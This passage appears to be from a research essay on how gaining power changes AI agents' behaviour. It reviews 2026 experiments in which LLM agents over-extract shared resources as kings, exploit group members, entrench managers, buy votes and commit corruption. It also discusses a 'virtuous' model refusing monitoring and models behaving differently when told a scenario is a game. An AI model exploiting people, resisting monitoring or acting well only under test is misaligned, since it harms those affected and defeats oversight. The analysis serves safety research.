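The prompts gave the payoff formula but did not tell agents to maximise their earnings. Stories about wicked kings probably don't explain the result either, because renaming the king "Agent D" changed nothing in the two models Borah tested this way.

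Selfishness alone doesn't explain it, because even a completely selfish king should hold back until near the end. If the other three agents take $30 between them, a king who takes the remaining $90 earns $30 and ends the game, while one who takes $30 leaves enough for the pool to refill and can earn $25 in every round. In a separate test, Borah asked six of the models to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable strategy that earned more over several rounds, and they answered correctly at least 92% of the time. Many of the kings didn't follow the sustainable strategy even though the model playing them could identify it as the better choice.

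In an earlier experiment, human kings took $18.16 on average. They played only one round, so they had no future income to protect. In the first of their 12 rounds, GPT-4o kings took $17.40 on average, GPT-5 kings took $25.80, and kings played by GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, took $72.60.

### When losing someone hardly matters

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) tested the effect of lost dependence more directly. Thirty agents running GPT-6 Luna could form groups to share a fixed cost of 1 point a round. A group's leader could take 0.4 points a round from any member, but a member who lost points this way always left at the end of a five-round period. The game had a 99% chance of continuing after each round.

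A departure hurts the leader less in a larger group, because more people remain to share the loss. Exploiting one member for five rounds gains the leader about 2.0 points. If nobody replaces that member, the expected future loss is about 2.3 points in a group of seven but 1.7 in a group of eight. A selfish leader therefore does better by treating everyone fairly in a group of seven, but by exploiting people in a group of eight.

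The researchers also gave Luna's decisions to GPT-6 Sol, a more capable model, to see what it would have done.

| | Started exploiting someone, groups of 3 to 7 | Started exploiting someone, larger groups |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 21% | 28% |
| Sol | 31% | 44% |

Both models exploited members more often when each one mattered less, as Emerson's account of dependence would predict. When Sol exploited a member and Luna did not, most of Sol's explanations mentioned that new or returning members would replace those who left. But the prompt told every agent to maximise its own payoff, so the experiment shows how a self-interested agent behaves when it depends less on others. It can't show whether sympathy or pride would have restrained such an agent.

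Other agents may do little to check one that holds power. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents elect a manager who could punish and reward the rest. Groups that all ran the same model kept their first manager in all 27 elections, because challengers split the vote. Groups that mixed models changed managers in only 4 of 48 elections.

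The design of institutions can still make a large difference. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) put models in government roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed severe corruption in 40% of runs under a federal system, but in none of the runs where agents shared authority and oversaw one another. Alibaba's small Qwen model did so in every run under every system. Each percentage comes from only about ten runs, so these figures are rough.

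### Machines that imitate and machines that learn from rewards

These results may have little bearing on brain-like AGI, because its motives would have a different source. Byrnes points out in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* that language models seek approval because they imitate people, while an agent that learns from rewards would have an approval drive only if its programmers wrote one in. He adds that almost all reward functions in published research respond to what an agent does, whereas the human approval drive also responds to thoughts.

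A language model learns from human text, so it may copy both the corruption and the guilt it has read about. A reward learner without social drives would copy neither, and power would only give it more ways to pursue its goals. Current models are a mix of the two, because developers train them on text and then with rewards.

Some researchers think language models' approval-seeking behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no position on this because he doesn't expect language models to lead to AGI.

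### What designers could change

Evolution shaped human drives for life among near-equals, but programmers could make different choices, starting by leaving out spite. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes spite as sympathy and approval with the sign reversed, so that an enemy's suffering or anger feels good. A machine without this reversal would not enjoy hurting a critic, though it might still stop caring about one.

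Programmers could also set the strength of each drive, including the middle setting for sympathy that Byrnes's optimist hopes to find. Byrnes suggests making it rewarding for the machine just to pay attention to people. This would give it a reason to notice people it didn't need, which could help with the loss of interest that van Kleef found in powerful listeners.

When programmers choose whose approval the machine seeks, they could include some people who are likely to object. They could also specify who counts as a person, so that people don't lose moral consideration when they stop being useful.

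All of this requires a reward function that can detect what people feel. Byrnes leans towards letting a machine learn about people from video, then finding and labelling its concepts of joy or contempt. Nobody has a complete model of human emotions to guide that work, and the labels could become outdated as the machine keeps learning.

Pride that would protect people from a powerful machine might also make the machine resist correction while it was still weak. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares models trained on different principles. In one pair of sample answers, which is too few to prove much, the model trained to be virtuous refused monitoring as a threat to its dignity, while the model trained to be subordinate accepted it.

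### Testing a machine before it has power

Researchers could test these designs on weak machines, but a weak machine may behave well only because it has little to gain by behaving badly. Suppose a machine overrides people's wishes whenever sB > A, where B is the pleasure it could cause them, s is the strength of its sympathy, and A is its displeasure at acting against their wishes.

If s is 1 and A is 50, the machine respects people's wishes in every test where it can cause at most 10 points of pleasure. Once it can cause 1,000 points, it overrides those wishes, although its motives haven't changed. For the machine to be safe at that level, s would have to be no more than 0.05. Yet a machine with s at 0.05 would make the same choices as one with s at 1 in all the early, 10-point tests.

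Something similar happened in Borah's experiment. GPT-5 kept the pool going in every run as an equal or a boss, but never as a king. Gemini-3.1-Flash kept it going as a king only when it could not lie. In the experiments by Seyedin and colleagues, three models made private deals for votes only when the manager's job came with a salary.

Developers could increase a machine's power in small steps and stop at the first sign of trouble. This works only if trouble appears while they can still stop the machine, and GPT-5 went from five successes to none in a single step. They could also simulate overwhelming power, but this works only if the machine treats the simulation as real. GPT-4o attacked far less often when told it was playing a game, and a superintelligence would be much harder to fool.

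Reading a machine's motives directly would avoid some of these problems. Researchers would still have to predict how those motives would change over years when nobody could correct them.
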